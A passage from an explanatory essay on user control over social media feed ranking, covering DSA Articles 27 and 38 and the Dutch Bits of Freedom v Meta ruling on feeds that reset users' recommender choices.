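Limits on users' settings are especially risky because users can't undo them. Whoever sets the minimum number of Tradition posts could raise it from two to 20 and still call it protection against filter bubbles. A platform with such limits should publish them, apply the same ones to everyone, and let outsiders check them with test accounts. It should also show users which posts are in their feed because of a limit rather than their own settings.

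### What EU law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users some protection against hidden ranking rules. Article 27 covers all online platforms, not only the largest, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. Platforms that recommend content must have terms and conditions that explain in plain language the main parameters of their ranking and why some matter more than others. They don't have to list every parameter, according to Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*. If a platform offers several ranking options, users must be able to switch between them at any time with a control that is easy to reach from the feed.

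The largest platforms have a further duty under Article 38, which Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems* reproduces. For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, which means analysing personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. A chronological feed of accounts the user follows could meet this requirement. Users can therefore demand an explanation and an option without profiling, but neither article obliges a platform to offer a setting for values, such as one that shows more posts expressing caring.

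A Dutch case tested how easy that way out must be. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between sections. In October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that this broke both articles (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The judges said that users' freedom to choose a recommender is fundamental to gathering information and matters especially before an election. They also said that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue", and ordered Meta to keep each user's choice and make the option easy to find.

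Meta said the changes would take six to 12 months, but introduced them for most Dutch users in January 2026, about three months after the ruling. The Court of Appeal Amsterdam upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. If the ruling stands, its reasoning would probably also count against a platform that offered a caring slider and quietly reset it between sessions.

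The order applies only in the Netherlands, and by July 2026 the European Commission had not issued guidance on how platforms should design these controls. Fabbri also questions whether people will use them. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research into how often users change their recommendation settings.
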